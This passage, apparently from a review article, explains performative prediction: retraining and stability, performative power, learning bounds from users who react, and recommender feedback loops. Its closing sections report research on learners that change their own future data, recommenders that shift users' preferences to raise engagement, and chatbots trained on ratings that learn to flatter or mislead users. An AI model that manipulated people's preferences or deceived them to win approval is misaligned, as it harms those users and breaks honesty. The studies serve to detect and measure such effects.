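Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If people react only weakly to predictions, retraining therefore ends up close to the optimum. When they react strongly, the optimum can be hard to find, because the performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex. A series of small improvements may then end at a model that is not optimal.

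An optimal model is also hard to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining on data from one deployment and seeing whether they get the same model. To check whether it is optimal, developers would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) adds that all methods for finding the optimum at that time needed strong assumptions about how outcomes respond to predictions.

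### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's performance into two parts. If the platform currently uses model φ and switches to θ, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the loss on current data, which a platform lowers by learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving people to new behaviour. A platform can make this change negative by steering people.

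In the visits example, a platform that currently predicts 10 has users who average 15. It could switch to a model that predicts 15 or to one that predicts 20:

| New prediction | Squared average error on current data | Change through deployment | Squared average error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | +6.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 25 | −25 | 0 |

A developer who learns only from current data will choose 15, while one who anticipates the reaction will choose 20, which looks inaccurate in testing but becomes accurate because users move towards it. In the insurance scenario, Shmueli and Tafti's platform kept its predictions fixed and adjusted its notifications to suit them. Here the notification rule is fixed, and the platform chooses the prediction that the rule will make true.

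Steering can happen even if neither developer intends it. Repeated retraining also ends at 20, and each step looks like ordinary learning.

### How far a firm can move its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's ability to steer. For each action the firm could take, such as deploying a different model, they ask how far each user's data would move from their present state, and average this distance over all users. Performative power is the largest such average:

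P = max over actions f of the average of E[dist(z, z_f)]

Here z is a user's current data, z_f is what the data would be after action f, and dist is a measure of distance. The investigator chooses dist and which actions and users to include.

If the app currently predicts 20 visits and could choose any prediction from 0 to 20, the biggest change it could make would be to predict 0, which would stop the notifications. If all users react alike, each would make 10 fewer visits, so P is 10. If the app currently predicts 10, its users average 15 visits, and no prediction in that range would change their visits by more than 5.

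P also limits the error on unmanipulated users. If the list of actions includes withdrawing the manipulation, P is at least as large as the average size of the manipulation effect. A stable model that correctly predicts each group's average outcome is wrong about unmanipulated users by exactly that effect. Its average error on them therefore cannot exceed P, so the error is small when the firm has little power over its users.

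Hardt and colleagues prove a related limit on how much a firm can gain by steering users. If a firm only fits its model to current data, its performative risk (the expected loss once the model has influenced users) is at most 4LP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power and L bounds how sharply the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power therefore can do no better than learn from current data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

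One analysis of competition uses a simple model in which people change their features whenever the benefit of a favourable prediction exceeds the cost of changing. In this model, a monopoly can have considerable power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Good alternatives reduce that power, and when two firms offer perfect substitutes and users always pick the better deal, each firm's power falls to zero.

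However, competition does not necessarily return users to their baseline. In another of their market models, users divide evenly among many identical firms, and as the number of firms grows, the market approaches a stable model of the monopoly case. In the visits example, every firm would predict 20 and users would still average 20, although no single firm could change that average much.

The results on feature changes assume that people respond rationally and all in the same way, an assumption economists and sociologists have long criticised. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that it produces unrealistically abrupt reactions. Stable models can also cease to exist in such a theory as soon as some fraction of people do not act strategically.

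Measuring performative power requires less theory. If a platform swaps the first and second items on a page, the change in what people view or click gives a lower bound on its power, as long as what one viewer sees does not affect what another consumes.

### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

The retraining theorem does not cover abrupt reactions to predictions, but many organisations act on thresholds. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. Two nearly identical predictions on either side of that level can then lead to quite different outcomes.

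Perdomo proves that accurate prediction is possible even when predictions change outcomes, if the forecaster may choose partly at random between predictions. Outcomes can depend on predictions in any way, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits and predictions do not change people's features. Accuracy here means multicalibration, which requires predictions to match outcomes on average, both overall and across many chosen groups of people and levels of prediction. The proof gives a practical method that often needs about as much data and computing as the same task would if nobody reacted to the predictions. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, the resulting predictions are also performatively stable.

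Choosing randomly between forecasts can make them accurate on average, even when no single forecast would be accurate. For example, an event might happen one percentage point more often than forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often when it is higher. If a forecaster picks 50% and 50.1% equally often, the event will happen 51% of the time after the first and 49.1% after the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%.

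This forecast is accurate on average but almost useless, because it gives everyone about a 50% chance. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, so the expected squared error would be 0.01. Perdomo concludes that calibration is too weak a goal when predictions shape outcomes, because it ignores what a forecaster could achieve by influencing them.

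Choosing the forecast with the lowest error is not safe either. In the same example, a forecast of 100% also has a squared error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is finishing school, the 100% forecast leads almost everyone to graduate and the other forecast leads almost nobody to, yet their squared errors are the same. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* points out that the loss function can also reward good outcomes, so developers need not choose forecasts on accuracy alone.

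### Shifts that the model only partly causes

In the basic framework, only the deployed model can change the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes from outside, such as seasons, new policies and market forces. At time t the data come from the mixture

(1 − w)D(θ) + wP_t

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and w is its share, which may also vary over time. Retraining now works if ε < γ/[(1 − w)β], using the smallest value that w takes. This is a weaker condition than before, because the unaffected part of the data steadies the process.

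If half of the records in the visits example come from people whom the model doesn't affect and who average 10 visits, the overall average is 10 + 0.25θ and the stable prediction falls from 20 to 13.3. This is 3.3 too high for the unaffected half and 3.3 too low for the others, who average 16.7. Including unmanipulated users therefore brings the prediction closer to the baseline, but not all the way. With the stronger reaction of 1.2 visits per predicted visit, it would also make retraining settle at 25 instead of growing without limit.

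The stable model also changes when outside conditions change. If the holidays raise the unaffected users' average from 10 to 14, the stable prediction rises from 13.3 to 16. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure the extra loss that retraining accumulates compared with a changing series of stable models. They tested this on credit records for 30,000 people with simulated reactions. Retraining did better when the outside distribution's share shrank quickly if that distribution changed at random in every round, but a larger share helped if it stayed fixed.

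Lee and Zrnic call their assumptions about the loss and the distribution map "fairly restrictive". The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of earlier deployments. Lasting habits violate this assumption because they carry the effects of earlier deployments forward. Some extensions of the theory allow for such effects, and retraining can still converge if the reactions are mild enough.

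## Generalising from a sample that has reacted to the model

Most work on performative prediction assumes that developers see the whole distribution each model produces, or draw a fresh sample from it every round. A real platform usually has records of some users and wants to predict others. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers can learn about everyone else from users who have already reacted to a model.

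The answer depends on who reacts. In one of their examples, a navigation company tests a routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area:

- Only the sample reacts. The test drivers change their routes because of the predictions, and the company retrains the model on their new behaviour. It wants to know how well the model describes drivers who have never seen a prediction.
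- Only the population reacts. The company trains the model on drivers who have not seen its predictions, then releases it to everyone.
- Both react. The company retrains the model during the test and then releases it.

When only the sample reacts, the company trains its model on manipulated users and applies it to unmanipulated ones. The theory assumes that the first sample was random and that nobody in it had reacted yet, which gives the company a better starting point than many platforms have.

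### Sampling, reaction and complexity

For this case, Theorem 3.7 limits the model's excess risk. This is the difference between its expected loss on people who have not reacted and the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could achieve on them. With high probability:

excess risk ≤ sampling term + reaction term + complexity term

The sampling term allows for chance differences between the original sample and the population. It shrinks slowly when each record contains many variables. With four features and one outcome, halving it takes 32 (2⁵) times as many people.

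The complexity term is larger for richer families of models because they have more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Halving the term requires four times as many people in the sample.

The reaction term covers the difference between training on the original records and training on records that changed in response to the model. If at most m of the n people in the sample change in any round, then after k rounds it is:

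L × A × D × (m/n)^(1/p) × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1))

L limits how fast the loss can change, A limits how much the trained model can change when its data change, and D is the greatest possible distance between two records. The formula includes D because the theory takes into account how many people's records changed but not by how much, so the formula has to cover the largest possible change. The exponent depends on how the theory defines the distance between two sets of records. With p = 2, as in the paper's illustrations, this part of the formula equals 0.1 if 1% of people react and 0.2 if 4% react.

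A larger sample does not shrink this term if the same share of people reacts.

### When retraining multiplies the reaction

The growth factor is r = ε(1 + A), where ε is the most that people's data can move per unit of change in the model or in the previous round's data, and A is the most that the retrained model can move per unit of change in the data. A one-unit change in one round's data can therefore move the next round's data by at most ε directly and εA through the retrained model.

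If r is below 1, the sum in the reaction term stays below 1/(1 − r) however often the developers retrain. For example, with A = 2 and ε = 0.2, r is 0.6 and the sum stays below 2.5. If r is 1, the sum grows by the same amount each round, and if r is above 1, it grows exponentially. With A = 2 and ε = 0.5, r is 1.5 and the sum exceeds 113 after ten rounds.

This describes the limit on the error, but the error itself may behave differently. For the users who average 10 visits plus half a visit for each predicted visit, ε is 0.5 and A is 1, so r is 1. The first deployment raises the average by 5 visits, so the theoretical limit on the total shift after ten rounds is 50 visits. The average actually rises from 10 to just under 20 and stays there.

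### German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. Many employment services predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer training to the people at highest risk. If the training works, it makes the predictions less accurate.

The illustration follows 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts whether they will remain unemployed over a 14-day period. After 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 people (3%), and the researchers refitted the model to the new records. They report with 95% confidence that the refitted model's generalisation gap, its loss on the population minus its loss on the training sample, is at most about 0.3 nats. The reaction term accounts for 0.29 nats of this bound.

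A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A prediction's log loss in nats is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A 50% forecast always has a log loss of 0.69 nats. An increase from 0.3 to 0.6 nats is like lowering the probability given to the true outcome from 74% to 55%, so a gap of 0.3 would be large.

The published figure is also lower than the stated constants imply. The calculation takes a square root in the sampling term, but the theorem requires a fourth root for the stated four dimensions. It also multiplies √(m/n) by 5/3, although the stated constants give a factor of about 5. With both corrections, the bound is roughly 0.2 + 0.9, or 1.1 nats, which is more than the loss of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance.

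Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise "a mere illustration", because applying the bounds properly would require historical records of predictions, which are rarely available. The 1,816 people are those whose features changed, and some of those changes may have had nothing to do with a prediction.

### Training that always works

A second exercise uses real records and simulated reactions. The researchers used the records of 41,585 people 60 days after they lost their jobs and assigned training to those with the highest predicted risk, varying the share of people assigned from 1% to 50%. They assumed that training always works, so everyone assigned to it changed from unemployed to employed. They then retrained the model and considered what would happen if the agency applied the same policy across Germany. The bound remains valid if some training fails, because fewer people then change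 status.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that predictions become less reliable as more people receive training, but they plot a bound on the generalisation gap, not a measured error. With the constants in their appendix, the reaction part of the bound is 56 nats times the square root of the share trained, which is 5.6 nats at 1% and about 40 at 50%. The log loss of the models they allow cannot exceed about 5.3 nats, so the bound is too loose to be informative at any share they tried.

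### A sample that agrees and a population that defies

The bound is so loose partly because it allows for an extreme case. In the routing example, drivers in San Francisco would trust the app and make its predictions come true, while other drivers would do the opposite. The model would be accurate during the test but inaccurate after release. Rodemann and colleagues call the misleading sample an "empirical echo chamber".

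Under the paper's assumptions, this case cannot occur if the sample is large enough. The paper assumes that the sample and the population react by the same rule, and that two similar groups facing the same model remain similar. A large random sample resembles the population before the reaction, so it must also resemble it afterwards. Applying the second assumption directly limits the gap to L × ε times the original distance between the sample and the population. That limit does not depend on how many people react, and it shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

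Opposite reactions are more plausible if the test drivers are volunteers who already like the app. The theorem doesn't cover such a sample, because it assumes random selection.

### Keeping the first model

Based on the bounds, Rodemann and colleagues advise developers to keep the model they trained before anyone reacted and to use the later samples only to estimate how many people will react.

Pooling the later samples can make that estimate more precise. Suppose 1,000 people take part in five rounds, and 60, 40, 50, 30 and 20 of them change. The round with the most changes gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 7.2% for the population's response rate. Pooling all five rounds gives 4.5%. But pooling treats the rounds as independent. The same people take part each time, and some are probably more responsive than others, so the true uncertainty is likely to be greater.

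Keeping the first model is good advice for predicting people who will not react, because retraining can move a model away from their baseline, as it did in the visits example. The advice can fail if the population will react too. In the same example, the first model's prediction is 5 visits too low after its release, while the stable model's is correct. The first model has the tightest guarantee in the theory, but it doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. Many platforms also can't follow the advice because they have no records from before their users began to react.

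### Changing people and learning from them

Rodemann and colleagues see a basic trade-off between how much a model changes people and how much it can learn from them. An upper bound on the error that grows with m/n cannot establish this, because the actual error may stay the same as m/n rises. For example, when notifications change only users' features, m/n can be 100% without making a correct model less accurate.

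Evidence for a real trade-off has to come from lower bounds on error, which no method can beat. Learning theorists have proved such bounds for data that an adversary has altered. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes a well-known result that the error of any learning algorithm is essentially at least the share of altered examples. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) states that the best achievable error in a related model is proportional to that share. If an adversary altered 3% of the records, an error of about that size would be unavoidable in the worst case. Users who respond to a notification are not trying to mislead the model, so these bounds need not apply to them.

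The trade-off also depends on how a platform chooses whom to influence. In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, Wilder and Welle (2024) worked with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on rules that favour people in need but keep some randomness. Their designs often achieved 90% of the best possible performance in reaching high-need people. The designs also needed at most about twice the sample of an ordinary randomised trial to estimate the average effect of treatment.

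### What the assumptions exclude

The bounds require a strongly convex loss, as does Perdomo and colleagues' retraining theorem. Logistic regression meets this condition if it includes a standard penalty on large parameters, but neural networks generally do not. Rodemann and colleagues accept the restriction because developers choose the model and can check whether it meets the condition.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) does not require the loss to be convex in a network's parameters. It relies instead on the loss being convex in the network's predictions, as most losses are. This requires a different and stronger assumption about how sensitive people's behaviour is to the model, and developers do not control how people react.

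The weaker assumption is still demanding. With p = 2 and a yes-or-no outcome, even a smooth reaction can exceed the permitted sensitivity, because the measured distance can shrink much more slowly than the change in the model. Changing the outcome of one person in 10,000 gives a distance of 0.01, and changing one in a million gives 0.001.

### Learning when the reaction is known

Developers can draw stronger conclusions if they know how people will react. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study yes-or-no predictions by a learner who sees only data from before the reaction. They ask whether enough data will lead the learner to a nearly optimal model for people who do react.

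In their main setting, a prediction changes a person's probability of the outcome by a known linear formula. Suppose an app notifies everyone it predicts will buy, and the notification persuades a fifth of those who would not otherwise have bought. A user with a 45% chance of buying without the notification has a 56% chance with it. For this user, predicting "will buy" is therefore right 56% of the time, while predicting "won't buy" is right 55% of the time. The learner should predict a purchase for anyone whose chance of buying without the notification is above about 44%, instead of the usual 50%.

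Kirev and colleagues use this reasoning to define a corrected error score, which developers can calculate from the original data. They prove that any family of models learnable in the ordinary sense stays learnable under such reactions.

If developers know the formula's four constants only within certain ranges, some error can remain however much data they collect. Let w be the total width of the ranges. For any learning algorithm, there is a case in which its error rate has at least a 50% chance of being w/4 or more above the best possible. If w = 0.2, w/4 is five percentage points. Unlike the bounds in *Performative Learning Theory*, this result shows that some loss is unavoidable. The loss comes from uncertainty about the reaction rather than the number of people who react.

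In experiments on credit and income records with simulated reactions, training with the corrected score produced more accurate models than ordinary training when reactions were strong. When reactions made one outcome certain, accuracy approached 100% because the models learned to predict that outcome, and much of this success came from the predictions influencing the outcomes.

Kirev and colleagues also retrained the model repeatedly on the credit records. With one set of constants, retraining settled on the same model as the corrected score, and with another it alternated between two models. In the second case, a prediction of default made default less likely, while a prediction of repayment raised the chance of default above one half. Each model therefore produced data that favoured the opposite prediction.

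### Error inherited from earlier rounds

Chance errors can also pass from one model to the next. If an unlucky sample makes a model's prediction too high, deploying the model increases the behaviour it predicts, and the next sample reflects that increase. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) study this process in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, where developers draw a fresh sample after each deployment. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extend the work in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* to another training method and to systems that help generate their own training data.

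Both papers ask how far a model trained on samples may be from the one that developers would get by retraining on the whole population. For a single prediction, the variance of this difference follows a simple rule when samples are large:

new variance = g² × old variance + variance from the current sample

Here g is how much the next prediction changes when the current one changes by one unit. In the visits example g is 0.5, so after many rounds the variance is 1/(1 − 0.5²), or 1.33, times that of a single sample. A nominal 95% confidence interval that ignores the variance inherited from earlier rounds would contain the true value only about 91% of the time.

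Gao and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a simulated lending market with strong feedback. Intervals that ignored inherited error contained the true value 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for intervals that accounted for that error. With mild feedback, the two methods gave almost identical results. Developers who do not know how strong the feedback is can estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of a model and comparing the resulting data.

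These methods also assume strong convexity and bounded sensitivity, and they describe uncertainty about models of people who react, not about the baseline.

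## Feedback loops in systems retrained on user behaviour

In the theory of retraining, the distribution map combines all of a model's influence. A recommender system, which chooses the songs, videos or products each user sees, influences behaviour in at least two ways: it limits what users can click on, and it may change what they like. These two effects need different corrections, but the platform's logs don't separate them.

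### Once round the loop

Suppose a video app shows ten recommendations on its home page. Its users like cooking and travel videos equally, and click on 10% of the videos they see of either kind. The app then goes through four steps:

1. It shows each user seven cooking videos and three travel videos, because an early model happened to favour cooking.
2. Users click on an average of 0.7 cooking videos and 0.3 travel videos per visit.
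3. The app logs the clicks, 70% of which are on cooking videos.
4. The developers retrain the model on the log, and the new model gives cooking 70% of the places on the home page.

The new page has the same mix as the old one, so the accidental imbalance persists. If the model gives popular categories a larger share of places than their share of clicks, the imbalance grows. For example, if it divides the places in proportion to the square of each category's clicks, cooking's share rises from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then almost 100%.

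Nobody's tastes change in this example. Developers can correct for the unequal exposure by dividing clicks by the number of times the app showed each kind of video, which gives a click rate of 10% for both. To do this, they need a log of what the app showed, and the app must still show some travel videos.

Dividing clicks by exposure doesn't help if the recommendations change what people like. Suppose a month of mostly cooking videos raises users' click rate on them from 10% to 15%. The log correctly records 15%, but a model that learns this rate will overestimate new users' click rate by five percentage points.

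Cheng and colleagues use the term "steerability of consumption" for the difference in average consumption that a platform causes by changing its recommendations. This difference includes both effects. To separate them, the app could show a random half of its new users more cooking videos for a month, then show all the new users the same page. Everyone would then have the same choices, so any difference in clicks between the two halves would come from changed tastes or habits.

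### A simulation with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a feedback loop in which users' tastes cannot change, so any effect on behaviour must come from what the system shows. The paper uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for what happens when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations.

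Each simulated community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive in every time interval. Each user picks one item per interval and never picks the same item twice. An item's utility to a user ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the user's fixed preferences and the item's fixed attributes. Users can already see about 98% of this value, so recommendations add little information and influence users mainly through the order of the list. A user multiplies the value they can see by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place has to look 6.3 times as good as the top item to be chosen over it.

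The simulation compares four practical recommenders. One ranks items by popularity, one matches items' attributes to a user's profile (content filtering), one uses the choices of a user's contacts (social filtering), and one infers hidden tastes from patterns in past choices (matrix factorisation). The benchmarks are a random order and an ideal order based on the true utilities.

Chaney and colleagues ran each recommender on two schedules. In one, users saw only the newest items for 50 intervals, then the system trained once and recommended items for another 50. In the other, the system started after ten intervals and retrained in each of the remaining 90. The paper lists each run as 1,000 intervals long, but both schedules add up to 100. The 1,000 may be the number of items, since ten arrive per interval. All results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

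Chaney and colleagues measure how similar two users' behaviour is with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two users each chose 50 items and have 20 in common, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. Users with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so Chaney and colleagues compare each pair's index with the index the same pair would have under ideal recommendations.

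After a single round of training, pairs of similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal, then drifted back. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap between similar users above the ideal level. The excess kept growing as retraining continued, with no matching gain in utility. Randomly chosen pairs also became more alike than under the ideal, most under popularity ranking and least under content filtering.

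Users who lost more utility relative to the ideal also tended to be more like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop pushes some people into poor choices. The correlation could also arise because a model that estimates someone's unusual tastes poorly gives that person bad recommendations and groups them with the wrong neighbours.

Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users' choices overlap by about the same amount, but matrix factorisation concentrated those choices on fewer items. Concentration was measured with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.

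A model trained on the later intervals would underestimate how much tastes vary within the community. It could still predict choices well while the same rankings continued, but it would do worse if the same people chose from an unranked catalogue, even though their preferences had not changed.

### Newer simulations and live experiments

Later simulations start from real records, but their results depend on what they compare. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchases and reported that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular products. A few months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the finding about individual purchases, using records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users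 of Last.fm, a music service. In this simulation, each user follows a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently, and the recommender retrains at regular intervals.

With the probability of following a recommendation held fixed, the variety of individual users' consumption fell over the simulation under every recommender and on both datasets. Comparing users only at the end can hide this decline, because those who followed more recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption. Suppose light users of recommendations go from 20 product categories to 15, and heavy users from 28 to 21. The heavy users still buy from more categories at the end, although both groups have lost a quarter of their variety.

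Simulated users' choices could narrow over time even without a recommender, because 80% of the items they consider when choosing independently are either popular with everyone or familiar from their own history. Showing that recommendations caused the fall over time therefore requires a comparison with users who never follow them.

Experiments on live platforms have often produced conflicting findings on how recommendations affect variety, according to a review by Barlacchi and colleagues. Some studies found that recommendations broaden what individuals consume while concentrating demand overall. Others found that they narrow individual choices or make music listening less varied. Findings on political content also conflict, and one large experiment found no short-term filter-bubble effect on attitudes.

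In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the algorithmic feed changed which accounts people followed. Those follows are an obvious feature for later models that predict clicks, but the experiment did not test whether a model retrained on them predicts other people's behaviour less well. The effect described by Chaney and colleagues is therefore plausible, but its size on real platforms is unknown.

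### Offline tests favour systems like the old one

Before trying a new recommender on users, developers usually test it "offline", on behaviour they have already logged. Chaney and colleagues warned that such tests favour systems similar to the one running when the platform collected the data. For example, many researchers test their methods on ratings from MovieLens, a website that recommends films by finding patterns in users' ratings. Methods that work the same way will probably score higher on these data than they should.

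*Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015) measured this bias at Viadeo, a professional social network. Viadeo let users list skills on their profiles, and 330 and 430 days after launching this feature, it ran campaigns recommending more skills. The offline test hides one skill from a user's profile and checks whether an algorithm includes it among five suggestions.

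The researchers tested two deliberately crude algorithms, each of which suggests its own fixed set of five skills to everyone. One suggests the skills that Viadeo recommended most often in the period around the campaigns. The other suggests common skills that Viadeo did not recommend in that period. The first algorithm's score rose by more than 25% and the second's fell by 33%, even though neither algorithm ever changes.

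Such an algorithm's score is the chance that the hidden skill is one of its five. If the promoted skills make up 8% of the test cases before a campaign and 10% afterwards, the score rises by a quarter, although the algorithm has no new information about any user.

The new entries may be accurate. Someone who adds "project management" after a prompt may have managed projects for years, in which case the campaign made the profile more complete. But the higher score is a poor guide to which skills people list without a prompt.

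De Myttenaere and colleagues reweighted the test cases to restore the earlier mix of skills. This steadied the scores of the two fixed algorithms, but not those of two more realistic ones that base their suggestions on other users' profiles. The campaigns had also changed which skills appear together, and adjusting how often each skill appears cannot undo that.

A biased score would matter less if it affected every model equally, because developers mostly want to know which model is best. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) tested whether the bias changes how models rank in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. They trained 104 models on ordinary ratings and ranked them twice, once on held-out ordinary ratings and once on ratings of randomly chosen items.

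Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On music ratings from Yahoo!, τ between the two tests' rankings was 0.62, so the tests agreed on the order of about 81% of pairs of models. On Coat, a small dataset from a simulated clothes shop, τ was 0.20, so they agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

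A few very popular items can decide which of two models scores higher in an ordinary test. On the Yahoo! data, where a perfect ranking scores 1, one model beat another by 0.270 to 0.266 in the ordinary test but lost by 0.169 to 0.172 on randomly chosen songs. Five of the 1,000 songs, which made up 8% of the test ratings, accounted for the reversal. Without them, the second model also won the ordinary test, by 0.250 to 0.218. In MovieLens, removing four of the 3,449 films reversed the order of two models in the same way, but that dataset has no ratings of randomly chosen films to show which model is better.

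In Simpson's paradox, a trend holds within every group and reverses when the groups are combined. These examples do not strictly fit that definition, because the two groups of items disagree with each other and the result depends on how much weight the popular items get. The evidence from Coat is also ambiguous. Its users picked the items for the ordinary ratings themselves, so the poor agreement may reflect what shoppers choose to rate rather than the influence of an earlier recommender. Viadeo's data are clearer evidence of that influence, because the scores changed after campaigns with known dates.

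### Whether a system can learn to make people predictable

In all these cases the developers wanted accurate predictions, and the distortion was a by-product. A system might also improve its score by making users easier to predict, even if nobody intended this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training produces such behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in the data caused by an algorithm's behaviour. It can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads drivers to avoid the crash it predicted.

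A system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. Whether it acts on that incentive depends partly on how it learns. A method that only fits the current data gives the system no credit for making later data easier to predict, so the incentive stays hidden, but other methods can reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues built small "unit tests" to find out which training methods produce learners that change their future data to make it easier to predict. In one test, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error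 to about 1.25 but reduces the first number's error to zero, so in the long run the total falls to about 1.25 per round.

Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy, but population-based training, which developers use to tune learning systems automatically, often did. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 would get easier data and a better score, so the procedure would copy it, even though nobody had changed how learners were scored. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement.

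An algorithm can also learn to influence its future data without selection among learners or any planning, through a misleading correlation in its own records. In another test, an action called "defect" earns half a point more than "cooperate" in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. Because the learner usually repeated its previous action, it tended to cooperate in rounds where its earlier cooperation had already raised the reward. Its value estimates then attributed that benefit to the current action.

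Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where showing users a type of article increases their interest in it, and users return more often if the top article suits them. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above about 60%. After a few hundred steps, the whole audience was typically a single type of user.

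A model's average accuracy can rise because users leave, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a model's predictions are correct 90% of the time for half of its users and 60% of the time for the other half, for an average of 75%. If everyone in the second half leaves, the average rises to 90%, although the model has not improved and would still be right only 60% of the time about the people who left.

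A remedy called context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their own influence. It worked well in the unit tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Changing preferences to increase engagement

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a problem that Stuart Russell, a co-author, had described, in which a system earns more engagement by making users' preferences more predictable. The simulated users' preferences are represented as directions on a circle, and all start near 130°. Users whose preferences lie in some other regions choose less randomly, which makes them easier to satisfy. Users gradually adapt their preferences to what they expect to see.

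One recommender maximises engagement with the next item only, while another uses reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over a series of choices. The second system shifted users' preferences away from their starting points and concentrated them in one region. The first did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives the total value of what users consumed, judged by three sets of preferences.

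| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted system | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

A platform would normally see only the first row, in which reinforcement learning is the better system. What it led users to consume had slightly negative value by their original preferences. When the researchers penalized it for moving preferences away from the other two standards, its engagement fell to 5.28, but its value by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

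Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms forecast such changes before deployment, using a model trained on how users behaved with earlier recommenders. Their forecasts show how hard it is to generalise from those users. The model estimated the unpenalised system's value at 1.28 when judged by users' original preferences, and at 2.05 when judged by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The true values were −0.08 and −1.09. The model overestimated both values, but it did rank the penalised system above the unpenalised one.

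Simulated users produce whatever effect their designers give them. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift on their news site happens "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to influence users. We therefore cannot use either paper to estimate how much real recommenders change people's tastes, or how often doing so improves the recommenders' scores.

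However, the designers did not decide which training methods would exploit the opportunity. In the unit tests, different methods produced different behaviour in the same environment and with the same measure of success. That is useful evidence about algorithms even if the users are unrealistic. A company could change how its recommender treats people by adopting a new tuning procedure, without changing the goal it sets.

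In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' behaviour became more alike even though their preferences were fixed. Narrower consumption on a real platform is therefore not enough to show that a recommender has changed what people want.

### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

The same problem occurs with chatbots, where the outcome is a user's rating. Many chatbots let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings to train the next version. The ratings are supposed to show which replies are good, but a reply can also earn approval by flattering or misleading the user. The reply is then an intervention that changes the rating used for training.

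In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, other language models rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

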